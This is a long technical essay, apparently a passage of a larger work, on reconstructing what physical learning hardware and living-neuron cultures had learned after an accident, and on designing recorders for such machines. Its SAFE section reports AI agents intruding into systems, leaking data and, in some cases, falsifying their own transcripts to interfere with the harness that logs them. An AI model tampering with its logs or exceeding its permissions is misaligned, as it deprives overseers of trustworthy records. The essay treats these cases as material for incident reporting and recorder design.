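A learning array usually shares a chip with the transistors that select and read its cells, so investigators can't move it to another unit as they did with the Lauda Air memory chips. If those transistors failed but the array survived, specialists would have to probe the array's wires directly.

Electron microscopy might work on a few phase-change cells. Syed's team cut through cells, imaged them, and saw glass in a cell after a reset pulse and crystal in one after a set pulse. Telling these extremes apart is much easier than measuring a conductance in between. In Syed's design, when the glassy region is only slightly wider than the electrode beneath it, a tiny difference in its radius greatly changes the conductance. The method destroys each cell it examines. It could help check whether an electrical reading was plausible, but fully reading hundreds of thousands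 of cells this way looks infeasible.

Fire particularly threatens phase-change chips because they are written with heat. Syed's cells held their states at 85°C, but the 260°C of a flight recorder's slow fire test would probably crystallise ordinary phase-change material and erase the differences between cells. Heat may also alter the states stored in memristors. *Experimental Investigation of Programmed State Stability in OxRAM Resistive Memories* (2018) found that relaxation increased with temperature, though further work was needed to exclude other causes. If investigators could estimate how hot a chip had become, they could heat sister units to the same temperature and measure how far the readings moved.

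### Can anyone copy the weights?

Hinton's case for mortal computation depends on chips whose learned state is no use anywhere else. In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023) reads Hinton as arguing that a system that has learned to exploit its own errors won't perform the same way if only its internal state is copied. The user accepts that a copy would be inexact but doubts that this matters much, and expects that scanning a chip and then training the copy to imitate the original would work better than imitation alone.

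That is a good answer for someone replacing an ageing machine, but an investigator whose machine no longer runs can't use imitation and needs to know how good the scan is by itself.

Copying the chips that exist looks slow but possible. Laboratories routinely read the values stored in their cells, and writing those values into another chip mainly takes time. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each cell needed about 50 programming cycles to get within 1 µS of its target, which comes to about 400 million cycles for eight million cells. Hinton's description would fit better if designers dropped the circuits for reading individual cells to save space and energy.

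It is harder to say whether the copy would behave the same. Joshi's classifier lost less than 0.2 percentage points of accuracy when the team moved it from software to a phase-change chip, which suggests that a network can stay accurate despite small errors in every weight. But the team had trained it with random noise added to its weights so that it would tolerate transfer to many chips. They calculated that on ImageNet, a harder set of images, training with noise gave about 6 points more accuracy after transfer than ordinary training. A network that had learned on a single chip would have adapted only to that chip's errors and might transfer much less well.

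Equal accuracy wouldn't show that two copies behave the same. If both score 93.75 percent on 10,000 test images, each gets 625 wrong, but not necessarily the same 625. When Renaudineau's bear classifier drifted, the few pictures it began to misclassify were mostly near the boundaries between species. Accidents may often involve such borderline cases, since clear-cut inputs are less likely to cause them. A copy is therefore least reliable on the kind of input an investigator most wants to test. Some errors in the copied weights may also lie along flat directions, where tests on the trained task wouldn't reveal them.

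A cell's effect also depends on its neighbours. In *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks*, Filippeschi, Brazzini and colleagues (2025) measured floating-gate cells singly and then in pairs. Two cells together passed less current than the sum of their separate currents, and the difference was largest when their control lines ran side by side. Modelling this interference let the researchers estimate the effective weights about twice as precisely. A list of conductances should therefore include each cell's position and how the laboratory measured it. Putting the values in the same positions on a sister chip would reproduce much of the interference, but the two chips' components would still differ slightly.

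An investigator would need more than the conductances to replay later learning. Renaudineau's team repeatedly sent the same series of pulses to devices, returning them to low resistance between repetitions. After many repetitions, the series lowered the conductance more than it had at first. Two cells with the same conductance can therefore respond differently to the next pulse because of their histories. As with the Pennsylvania circuit, a copied list of conductances may carry over f but not g.

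The French group built a simulator from the recorded responses of 1,268 real devices, and its learning curves closely matched those of the hardware. It is therefore a good surrogate for a typical array of this design. Predicting the behavior of one particular array would require recordings from that array's own devices, made before the accident.

### Unlearning and evidence

People may ask a company to delete what a device has learned about them. Removing the influence of particular data from a trained model is called machine unlearning, and on a chip that learns in place it may overwrite the only copy of the state that an investigator needs. The loss can be complete, as when the researchers reset every memristor in the French array to erase the earlier model before switching it from bears to birds.

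Lin and colleagues demonstrated unlearning on a memristor chip that recognised five faces. They froze the weights in the memristors and added a small set of digital weights, called an adapter, whose output modifies the network's. To make the network forget one person, they trained only the adapter until the network could no longer tell that face from another. They did this mainly to save energy, because rewriting the memristors would have taken about 93 times as much. They describe the unlearning as approximate and do not guarantee that all trace of the person has gone.

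This design makes it easy to preserve evidence, since the adapter is a small digital file and the device could save the old version before each deletion. But anyone who had the old version could restore the chip's ability to recognise the person who had asked to be forgotten. A company might keep the old version encrypted for a limited time, or keep only a record of when the deletion happened and whom it concerned, though that record would itself be personal data.

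A crash could also undo the deletion, because the adapter sits in memory that loses its contents without power, while the memristors keep theirs. Unless the device had saved the adapter elsewhere, an investigator who switched the device back on would probably find a network that recognised the deleted face again, and could mistake it for the one running at the time of the accident.

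## Cultures of living neurons

Unlike a memristor, which mostly settles if left alone after a write, a neuron in a dish keeps growing, gains and loses connections, fires even without stimulation, and dies within months. Researchers have nevertheless used such cells to control machines for more than 25 years. Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, traces the field to Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which began building robots controlled by cultured rat neurons around 1999. In 2004, Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida trained a culture of 25,000 rat neurons to pilot a simulated fighter jet.

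Neurons signal with spikes, voltage pulses that last about a millisecond. Technicians grow the cells in warm nutrient solution on a chip with electrodes. Each electrode can detect spikes from nearby cells or deliver a small pulse that may make them spike. An encoder program turns the state of a game or machine into pulses, and a decoder program turns the cells' spikes into commands.

Nobody can program the cells, so trainers can only stimulate the culture and see what happens. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024), in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, explain that engineers can set each parameter of an artificial network but not of a living one, where the function that turns inputs into outputs is unknown and keeps changing. In the notation used earlier, nobody can read or write w, and f changes too.

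### The Pong experiment

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system that connected cultures of roughly a million cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Some of the cells came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. Eight electrodes sent pulses to the cells. The choice of electrode showed where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approached. Spikes in some regions of the chip moved the paddle up, and spikes in others moved it down.

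When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes gave the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they gave random pulses for four seconds. Neither signal is an obvious reward or punishment for a neuron. The researchers were testing the free energy principle, the theory behind Ororbia and Friston's account of mortal computation. The principle implies that a culture should come to fire in ways that keep its input predictable, which in this game means hitting the ball.

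They compared the first five minutes of each session with the following 15.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Longer rallies later in the session? |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | Yes |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | Yes |
| Living neurons that received no stimulation | 42 | No |
| A chip with nutrient solution but no cells | 80 | No |
| Random noise in a simulation | 38 | No |

In the later period, both kinds of culture outperformed all three controls. The human cultures had started out worse than the cell-free chips, so part of their improvement was catching up. In a second experiment of 486 sessions, the researchers also tried replacing the feedback with silence or letting the ball carry on after a miss. Cultures improved only with the original feedback, which is good evidence that it mattered. The play was never impressive, and the Cognitive Wonderland blog post *Did Brain Cells on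 a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* rates it only slightly above random button-pressing.

The paper's language drew more criticism than its data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) objected to the claim that the cultures showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense, defined in their original paper as being "responsive to sensory impressions". They suggested that future papers include glossaries and acknowledged leaving some earlier work out of their introduction.

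An objection that drew less attention matters more to an investigator. Scientific American quoted the neuroscientist Takuya Isomura as saying it wasn't clear whether the neurons were acting to make their surroundings predictable or responding to some other aspect of the signals. If researchers can't settle that after hundreds of controlled sessions, they will find it even harder to explain a single failure.

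The cultures also seemed to learn the game from scratch in each session. The researchers found no robust improvement from day to day, which they thought unsurprising because cortical cells aren't specialised for long-term memory. A culture recovered in perfect health the day after an accident may therefore have already lost what it had learned before the accident.

### Which part of the machine learned?

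Later demonstrations have used more complicated tasks. According to the review *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, researchers have trained organoids, small balls of neural tissue grown from stem cells, to balance a simulated pole on a cart. In early 2026 a culture appeared to learn the shooting game Doom. Sean Cole, who wrote the software, warned in his notes that the decoder might be learning the game by itself.

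Buntz tested that worry by running the published software 451 times on one type of processor. The test used no living cells, so software generated even the "intact" neuron signal. With that signal, 27 percent of the games passed a set score, compared with 7 percent when random noise replaced it and 8 percent when silence did. The result shows that the decoder needed structured input. Finding out whether neurons had learned anything would require the same substitutions with a live culture.

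A group at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln uses reservoir computing, in which a culture turns each input into a complicated pattern of spikes. The group trains a layer of software to interpret the pattern but does not train the cells. Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri* reports that this approach cut the training time for the racing game Mario Kart from days to minutes. In unpublished work, the group found that the system retained what it had learned about the game after training on other tasks.

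The neurons may have retained something, or the memory may be in the software layer, which is an ordinary file that an investigator could copy. But the file is useful only with a culture that responds as the original did. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* points out that people often treat these networks as having fixed weights, although their synapses, the connections between neurons, keep changing. A saved layer may gradually stop matching even the culture it came from.

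### Renting neurons by the month

Cortical Labs, the Melbourne company behind DishBrain, began selling a self-contained machine called the CL1 in 2025. It costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026), and the company says the machine keeps neurons alive for up to six months. About 40 customers own one or pay for remote access. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) describes 120 units in Melbourne and a rack of 20 that started up in Singapore in August 2026.

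Published counts of the neurons in a CL1 differ. Nexithon Technologies gives about 200,000. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), whose experiments used the machines, gives about 800,000. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for the Singapore rack, which is also 800,000 per CL1.

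The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to organoids about half a millimetre across. At first the organoids survived only a few hours on the electrodes. By 2024 the best lasted 100 days, and FinalSpark's *Our update on biocomputers* (2025) reported a new record of seven months.

Because of these short lifetimes, operators have to replace the learner regularly. If no culture lasted longer than six months, a CL1 that has run for more than two years must have contained at least five, each with its own learning history. An investigator would have to check which culture was installed on the day of the failure before using any older test results.

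### What the electrodes miss

| System | Living cells | Electrodes recorded at once | Samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DishBrain | About 1 million | Up to 1,024 of 26,400 | 20,000 |
| CL1 | 200,000 or 800,000 neurons | About 60 | 25,000 |
| FinalSpark, per organoid | Thousands of neurons | 8 | 30,000 |

The sampling is fast enough to capture spikes, since a spike lasting a millisecond spans at least 20 samples. But there are far fewer electrodes than cells. DishBrain had about one active electrode for every thousand cells, and a CL1 has one for every 3,000 to 13,000 neurons. An electrode may pick up several nearby cells, but most of the culture can fire without being recorded.

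None of the electrodes measures an individual synapse. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, a modest assumption, 800,000 neurons would have 800 million. Researchers can look for signs of connections by checking which regions fire together. Kagan and colleagues found that activity in DishBrain's input and output regions rose and fell together more closely during play than at rest. But a correlation doesn't show whether one region drives the other or a third drives both.

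Stimulating the cells can also hide their activity, because each pulse swamps the electrodes. DishBrain's software ignored all 1,024 channels briefly after each pulse, so it could have missed the cells' first response. It did this because the control chips had appeared to play in a pilot study, and the researchers suspected that the software was counting its own pulses as spikes.

Software also throws away much of what the electrodes do pick up. FinalSpark records a spike when the voltage exceeds six times the usual noise and keeps three milliseconds around it. A weaker signal from a more distant cell doesn't reach the database. According to Cortical Labs' documentation, applications supplied with the CL1 save the times and locations of spikes but leave out the raw voltages unless the user asks for them. At two bytes a sample, the raw voltages from a CL1's 64 channels would fill about 280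 gigabytes a day, or 50 terabytes over a culture's six months. That is a lot of data for a laboratory instrument, but storing it is feasible.

Even a complete recording can be misleading if the connection between chip and cells changes. Jordan and colleagues found that an organoid needed more current to fire as it aged, perhaps because supporting cells had grown around the electrodes. The same pulse may therefore have a weaker effect in the fourth month than in the first, even if the network's synapses haven't changed.

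Recordings can at least show that a network's state has shifted. Jordan's team calculated an organoid's "centre of activity",

C = Σ F(k) · P(k) / Σ F(k),

where P(k) is the position of electrode k and F(k) is the number of spikes it detected in half a second. They measured C 100 times before and 100 times after a burst of rapid stimulation. A simple classifier could tell the two sets apart with 95.5 percent accuracy. Some of the difference could be ordinary drift, because the second set came later. And C is only a pair of coordinates, which many different patterns of firing would share.

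FinalSpark's records of the cells' surroundings might be more useful in an inquiry, because a stalled pump is much easier to establish as a cause than a change in a million synapses. The records cover temperature, gas levels, the flow of nutrients and every opening of the incubator door. FinalSpark also uses cameras to check for bubbles, contamination and dying tissue.

The CL1 keeps its recordings, software and life support in one box, so a fire could destroy both the culture and the evidence of what it did, unless someone had copied the recordings elsewhere. Cortical Labs provides a simulator that can play back a recording, but its simulated neurons don't respond to stimulation, so an investigator can use it to watch the failure again but not to find out what the culture would have done with a different input.

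### Reading a dead culture

Once the cells die, their structure is the only evidence left in the dish. To map it, technicians soak the tissue in aldehydes, chemicals that lock its proteins in place, then stain it with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into slices about 40 nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs every slice, and software traces each nerve fibre from one image to the next.

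Kagan's team fixed and stained some of its cultures in much the same way, but then dried them, coated them with gold and photographed only the surface. The pictures show dense tangles of fibres across the electrodes, but not which neuron connects to which.

Full wiring maps have become much larger. Biologists published the first nearly complete one in 1986, for a roundworm with 302 neurons. In 2024 a consortium finished an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex followed in 2025, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A FinalSpark organoid has roughly a fifteenth of that volume, so mapping a dead one looks technically possible. But the mouse map took a large team several years, and few accident inquiries would have that much time or money.

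The tissue also has to reach the laboratory in good condition. Cells start to break down when their supply of nutrients and oxygen fails, and synapses may disappear before anyone chemically fixes the tissue. Putting the dish on ice might gain time, but it could also remove dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses sit. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) cites experiments in which spines vanished from mature neurons in the cold and grew back in the same places when the tissue warmed up. A culture fixed while cold might therefore appear to have lost connections that were only temporarily missing.

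Even a good map wouldn't show how the network behaved. The size of a synapse is a rough guide to its strength, but the pictures generally don't show how many receptor molecules it has or how readily the receiving neuron fires. Both can change with learning. A map of the roundworm's wiring has been available for 40 years, yet the neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey gave a median estimate of about 2045 for a faithful emulation of the animal.

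A computer model built from a fly's wiring has partly reproduced its feeding behaviour. Flies share this instinct, so the modellers could draw on general knowledge of the species. But an investigator of a failed culture wants to know what one particular network had learned, and no two cultures grow the same wiring.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain would retain

The survey asked more directly how much structure alone could reveal. In 2024 Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues contacted both specialists in how brains store memories and people who had submitted work to a conference on computational neuroscience. They received 312 responses, 33 from the specialists, and 230 people finished the questionnaire.

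Respondents estimated the probability that an animal's brain would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories" if technicians preserved it perfectly with aldehydes and then stored it in the cold. The median was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so comparatively few respondents gave an answer near the median. The memory specialists' median was 30 percent and the other group's was 50 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

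Respondents also estimated the chance that someone could build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median was 40 percent with a structural map and recordings from other animals of the species, and 62 percent with recordings from the same animal. The second case also assumed that the map captured every detail that mattered, so the recordings may not account for the whole increase.

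These are opinions about long-term memory in an ideal case, from the 7 to 12 percent of invitees who responded. There is fairly good evidence that long-term memories are stored in the brain's structure, because patients keep them after surgeons cool the brain until its electrical activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* warns that short-term memory is more likely to depend on passing states of the cells, which current methods may not preserve. DishBrain learned in five minutes and had apparently lost what it learned by the next session, which looks much more like short-term memory. The survey's 41 percent is therefore probably too optimistic for such a culture.

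### Investigating a failure today

Suppose a culture steers a delivery robot and the robot hits someone. The encoder and decoder are ordinary programs, so if the recordings survive, an investigator can run the robot's sensor data through a copy of the encoder and the recorded spikes through a copy of the decoder. If the copies reproduce the pulses and the steering command, the originals were working as written, and the investigator next examines the cells and whether anyone trained or designed the software badly.

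Investigators might then find in the incubator's log that the nutrient flow had stopped an hour earlier, which would be a convincing explanation if the firing had changed soon afterwards. If older recordings showed that the same input had produced the same spikes for weeks, the response was probably already established in that culture, and somebody could have caught it in testing.

Without such a clue, the investigator could say that the culture produced the spikes that turned the robot, but not why. If the culture is still alive, repeating the input may help, although each pulse can change the cells and long tests can kill them. DishBrain's cultures didn't tolerate more than an hour and a half of testing at a time. If the culture is dead, nobody can yet determine from its remains whether different sensor readings would have made it steer the robot the other way.

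## Designing a recorder for a machine that keeps learning

Someone has to save the evidence from a neuron culture or a capacitor circuit while the machine is still working. Engineers have designed recorders for robots and AI agents, and NASA has flown an aircraft that logged the weights of the neural network helping to fly it.

### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, argued that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store sensor readings and relevant details of the robot's internal state. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) applied the idea to robots with a separate module for ethical reasoning, and expected a log of that module's states to show exactly why a robot had made a wrong decision. That may work if each state has a readable meaning, which a learned weight rarely has. The paper left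 open what else the recorder should store, how often and for how long, and how to protect privacy.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) answers some of these questions with a draft standard. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, each motor's commanded and actual positions, and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) mentions working versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO.

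The draft has no field for learned weights, although manufacturers can define their own fields. It also limits a record to 99,999,999 characters. A readout of a billion weights at 6 bits each, written as hexadecimal text, takes 1.5 billion characters and would need at least 16 records.

Winfield's group tested its recorders by staging accidents and asking investigators to explain them. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident with a Pepper care robot. According to RoboTIPS (2022), the project behind the tests, two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses, read the log and correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident. Pepper was following a pre-programmed behaviour, so the exercise didn't test whether investigators can use a log to explain something a machine has learned.

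*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker wore a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. In the story, the worker scuffles with a colleague, who falls. Later the frame stops responding, causing a box to drop on the worker's face. The recorder stored 12 values once a second, covering muscle signals, the frame's decisions, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

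The recorder accidentally captured nothing from the muscle sensors that day. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that the worker hadn't used the frame to push his colleague, but without the muscle signals the investigators had little confidence in that conclusion. They were much surer that the box fell because the frame lost power, since every value in the log dropped to zero at that moment. A fault in the recorder could also produce zeros, but the role-playing paramedic had found the frame too stiff to move, which supported the power-loss explanation, and the team had in fact cut the power.

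### An agent's software as its flight recorder

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting and studying incidents with AI agents. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents it as a draft for public comment, with contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation.

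Under the draft, members would report an agent that entered someone else's system without permission, leaked confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it shouldn't. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the evidence they would preserve, including prompts, traces of the agent's activity, its calls to other software, and its permissions and credentials. Members would send SAFE a first report within four business days, publish preliminary facts within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90.

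Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the harness, the software through which an agent acts, is its flight recorder, because it can see everything the agent does. The comparison is good, and it also holds for what a harness leaves out. A harness captures the agent's inputs and actions, much as cockpit recorders capture a pilot's, but it doesn't contain the weights. This hardly matters with an ordinary agent, since the developer has the weights on file. With a physical learner, the harness would survive but the part that had learned would not. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* says that "seeing what an agent did is only part of the picture."

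An agent may also be able to interfere with its harness, as some of OpenAI's agents did when they falsified their transcripts in July. The ethical black box has a one-way connection meant to prevent this, so a recorder for agents should probably have one too.

SAFE's influence is uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, were not members of the alliance.

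### The weights of NASA's F-15

NASA recorded the weights of a learning controller in flight on its NF-15B, a modified fighter. Engineers used it to test whether a neural network could help a pilot control a damaged aircraft.

On flights in 2003, the network learned but did not control anything. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) reports that the aircraft stored the network's outputs on board and radioed them to the ground. A second network, trained before the flights, contained an error because its training data described an aircraft with square engine nozzles, and this one had round nozzles. Engineers had noticed the error after poor handling on flights in 1999 and left it in to see whether the learning network would correct it.

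*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 a network learned in flight and changed how the aircraft handled. This version consisted of three small networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, which updated their weights 80 times a second. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* that an onboard computer wrote selected network signals to solid-state memory whenever the network was on. Engineers in the control room could also watch the weights live, as graphs and tables.

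In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes used the recorded weights to explain a fault. The flight computers had locked one of the two main tail surfaces to imitate damage. While the network was learning, one of the two test pilots found that his corrections set off a rolling oscillation. He rated the roll control 7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

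The engineers put the weights from the end of the flight task into a mathematical model of the aircraft. They changed one weight at a time and held all the weights constant during each run. The main cause of the roll problem was a weight in the pitch network that fed rolling motion into the pitch control. Changing it from 0.33 to zero made the roll response normal, but brought back some of the unwanted pitching that the network had learned to suppress. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.50 also fixed the roll problem, with no apparent drawback.

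The engineers then asked why the network hadn't made that change itself. Its learning rule ignored errors below a threshold, and the roll errors had stayed below it even during the oscillation. They had traced a pilot's complaint to a weight and then to a design setting, which is as much as an investigator could hope for from a record of learned state.

In Bosworth, *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, the network was tested on a different simulated failure that made the aircraft less stable. The network's weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, and one reached its limit when he repeated a test. Bosworth therefore analysed average weights and checked this approximation against the weights from several moments. A single saved copy would have misrepresented the flight as a whole.

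The pilots were learning too. One pilot rated the aircraft 6 and 5 on two tasks when he first flew it with its tail surface locked, and 3 on both when he flew it that way again later. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think he had started to move the stick diagonally without realising it, which could have affected how the network adjusted its weights. A recorder for a machine that works with people therefore needs to store their actions in as much detail as the machine's.

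Larson's team also replayed the flight by feeding the recorded movements of the stick, pedals and throttle into a simulation with the same network. The simulated aircraft's motion and the network's outputs closely matched the flight, except possibly for the small yaw signal. The replay had advantages that a large physical learner would lack: the manoeuvre was short, and the network was digital, had a few dozen weights at most, and used an update rule the engineers had written themselves.

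### Five kinds of record

Suppose a physical learner has a billion weights and makes 100 learning updates a second. A recorder could keep five kinds of evidence about it. The table gives the storage needed for 25 hours, the period that flight data recorders cover.

| Record | What it can recover | What it can't recover | Storage for 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | What the machine sensed and did | Most of the learned state | Depends on the sensors |
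| Each learning update | The state at any moment, if a full readout gives the starting point | Changes that no update commanded | 1.1 petabytes at one bit per weight |
| A full readout every minute | The state at each readout, apart from rounding | How the state changed in between | 1.1 terabytes |
| Answers to 1,000 fixed test inputs every minute | When the machine's responses changed | Which weights changed | 30 megabytes, with ten two-byte outputs per answer |
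| The state of sister units | Faults of the design, and its typical behaviour | What the lost machine had learned | None on the machine itself |

Inputs and outputs are essential because they show what happened and every replay needs them. They also let an investigator reject a surrogate that would have acted differently. But many learned states can produce the same outputs, as in the voltage divider.

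A log of updates is more powerful because an investigator can add up the changes without knowing the learning rule. This would have worked exactly on the Pennsylvania group's early circuit with digital resistors. A memristor doesn't always change by the same amount in response to a pulse, so a log of pulses would record only the intended changes. At 12.5 gigabytes a second, the full log would also overwhelm most machines.

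Some learning rules allow a much smaller log. If the direction of each change depends only on one sign for the cell's row and one for its column, the recorder can store just those signs, and the directions can be calculated later. A billion cells arranged in 1,000 grids, each 1,000 by 1,000, would need 2 million signs per update instead of a billion. That cuts the log for 25 hours of updates to about 2.3 terabytes.

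Fixed test inputs need few resources and show when the machine's behaviour changed. They test the whole machine, so they also detect a component that has aged or overheated. Ordinary test inputs miss changes along flat directions, but engineers could expose some of these by adding unusual conditions, such as an extra load on the divider. Learning has to be off during the tests, or the machine will learn from them.

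Sister units can reveal faults that every machine of the design shares. If a sister unit loaded with the lost machine's last readout gives nearly the same answers as that machine did, it can also serve as a surrogate. Operators would have to stop the sister units from learning soon after an accident, because those units drift too.

A readout every minute, combined with a continuous record of inputs and outputs, would let an investigator start from a known state and replay the last stretch before the failure. The readouts would also show roughly when each phase-change cell last changed, which the investigator must know to correct for the cell's drift. With living neurons, the recorder could store only spikes, stimulation, test responses and incubator conditions.

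### Taking a full readout every minute

At 6 bits each, a billion weights take up

10⁹ × 6 / 8 = 0.75 × 10⁹ bytes, or 0.75 GB.

One readout a minute for 25 hours makes 1,500 readouts, or about 1.1 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary solid-state drive. But the drive would have to withstand heavy writing, because a machine in constant use would record nearly 400 terabytes a year.

The designer could spread the same storage over a longer history. Keeping one readout a minute for the last hour and one an hour for the last 30 days takes 780 readouts, or 585 gigabytes. That would suit faults that develop over weeks, but it would leave less detail about the previous day.

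Getting the weights out of the hardware is harder than storing them. The French memristor group needed 15 microseconds per cell on its bench. At that rate, one converter would take more than four hours to read a billion cells. Finishing in a minute would take 250 converters working in parallel, and finishing in a second would take 15,000.

A slow readout also mixes values from different moments. If it takes a minute and learning continues, the machine makes 6,000 updates between the reading of the first cell and the last, so the result describes a state the machine was never in. Pausing learning for a one-second readout avoids this and takes up less than 2 percent of the learning time. The machine could keep acting during the pause if its circuits allowed cells to be read while in use.

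The recorder's energy use could be a problem for hardware valued mainly for its low power consumption. A drive that draws 5 watts and writes 500 megabytes a second would use 7.5 joules per readout, an average of an eighth of a watt. That is trivial in a car, but in a sensor designed to run on milliwatts it could exceed the power used by everything else. The converters would use more energy on top of this.

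Unlike the ethical black box, a full readout can't be completely passive, because measuring a component means applying a voltage or drawing current. Renaudineau's memristors lost little accuracy over about 45,000 readings each, but a machine read out once a minute would reach that count in 31 days. Designers would have to test how much disturbance their hardware tolerates over its service life.

### Replaying the minutes between readouts

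After the last readout, an investigator has to calculate how the weights changed up to the failure. Errors in that calculation accumulate in flat directions, where learning doesn't correct them. If the real machine has a constant bias b per update that the replay leaves out, the error after T updates is

b · T.

Random noise with standard deviation σ per update partly cancels itself, and the typical error is about

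σ · √T.

In this example, the weights range from −1 to 1 and the investigator can tolerate an error of 0.1. The values of b and σ below are illustrative.

| Source of error | Size per update | Updates before the error reaches 0.1 | Time at 100 updates a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 100 seconds |
| Noise | 0.001 | 10,000 | 100 seconds |
| Both together | – | About 6,200 | About 62 seconds |

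The bias is a hundred times smaller than the noise but has as large an effect after 10,000 updates, because it always acts in the same direction. With both present, one readout a minute is barely enough. Even at that rate, rounding to 6 bits adds an error of up to 0.016 at the start.

Measuring the machine's bias while the machine was intact would let the investigator subtract it, but the noise would remain. The limit would rise from 62 seconds to 100, and measuring b ten times more accurately wouldn't raise it further. At 100 seconds the typical noise error reaches 0.1, so about a third of flat directions would already be off by more than that. To keep 95 percent of them within the tolerance, the investigator would need a readout every 26 seconds.

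Halving the tolerance to 0.05 halves the time allowed by the bias but cuts the time allowed by the noise to a quarter.

If the machine survives and someone reads it soon after the incident, the investigator knows the state at both ends of the gap. The investigator can then identify most of any constant bias from the two readings, and the error from noise is greatest in the middle of the gap, at about half of σ√T. The interval between readouts could therefore be four times as long for the same accuracy. A recorder designed for accidents that destroy the machine can't rely on a reading after the incident.

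Some learners may also have chaotic dynamics, in which a tiny difference between two states grows exponentially. An initial error e₀ becomes

e₀ · 2^(T/D)

after T updates, where D is the number of updates in which an error doubles. If D is 1,000, a rounding error of 0.016 reaches 0.1 after about 2,700 updates, or 27 seconds. Storing 12 bits per weight instead of 6 would extend that to 87 seconds, for twice the storage. But each update's noise grows in the same way, and with σ at 0.001 it reaches 0.1 after about 19 seconds however exact the readout was. For such a machine, more frequent readouts are a better use of storage than more precise ones.

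Part of the chaos may come from the machine's surroundings. A robot that turns slightly further sees a different scene, learns something different and turns differently again. Replaying recorded inputs removes this feedback loop because the inputs are fixed. The loop returns when the investigator asks what would have happened if one input had been different, because the machine's new actions would have changed what it sensed afterwards. An investigator might therefore be able to replay a minute of what the machine did, but predict only a few seconds of what it would have done with a different input.

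### Triggers, protected storage and tampering

A recorder that overwrites its oldest data needs triggers for saving the important part, or that part may be overwritten too, as happened on Alaska Airlines Flight 1282. Obvious triggers include an impact, a sudden loss of power, an emergency stop, and a person taking over the controls. Near misses should also trigger a save. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* argues that roboticists should study them as aviation does. For a machine that keeps learning, a sudden change in its answers to the fixed test inputs would be another useful trigger.

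In ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box*, the security manager Steve Tidwell goes further and proposes that the recorder suspend an AI agent when, among other triggers, its reasoning departs by more than 15 percent from its past pattern. He doesn't explain how to measure that percentage, and a machine that is meant to learn will eventually depart from its past pattern. A false alarm that stops a vehicle in traffic could cause an accident, while one that only saves a copy wastes some storage. It would be safer for the recorder to save a copy and keep recording when a sensitive trigger fires, and for a separate system with a higher threshold to stop the machine.

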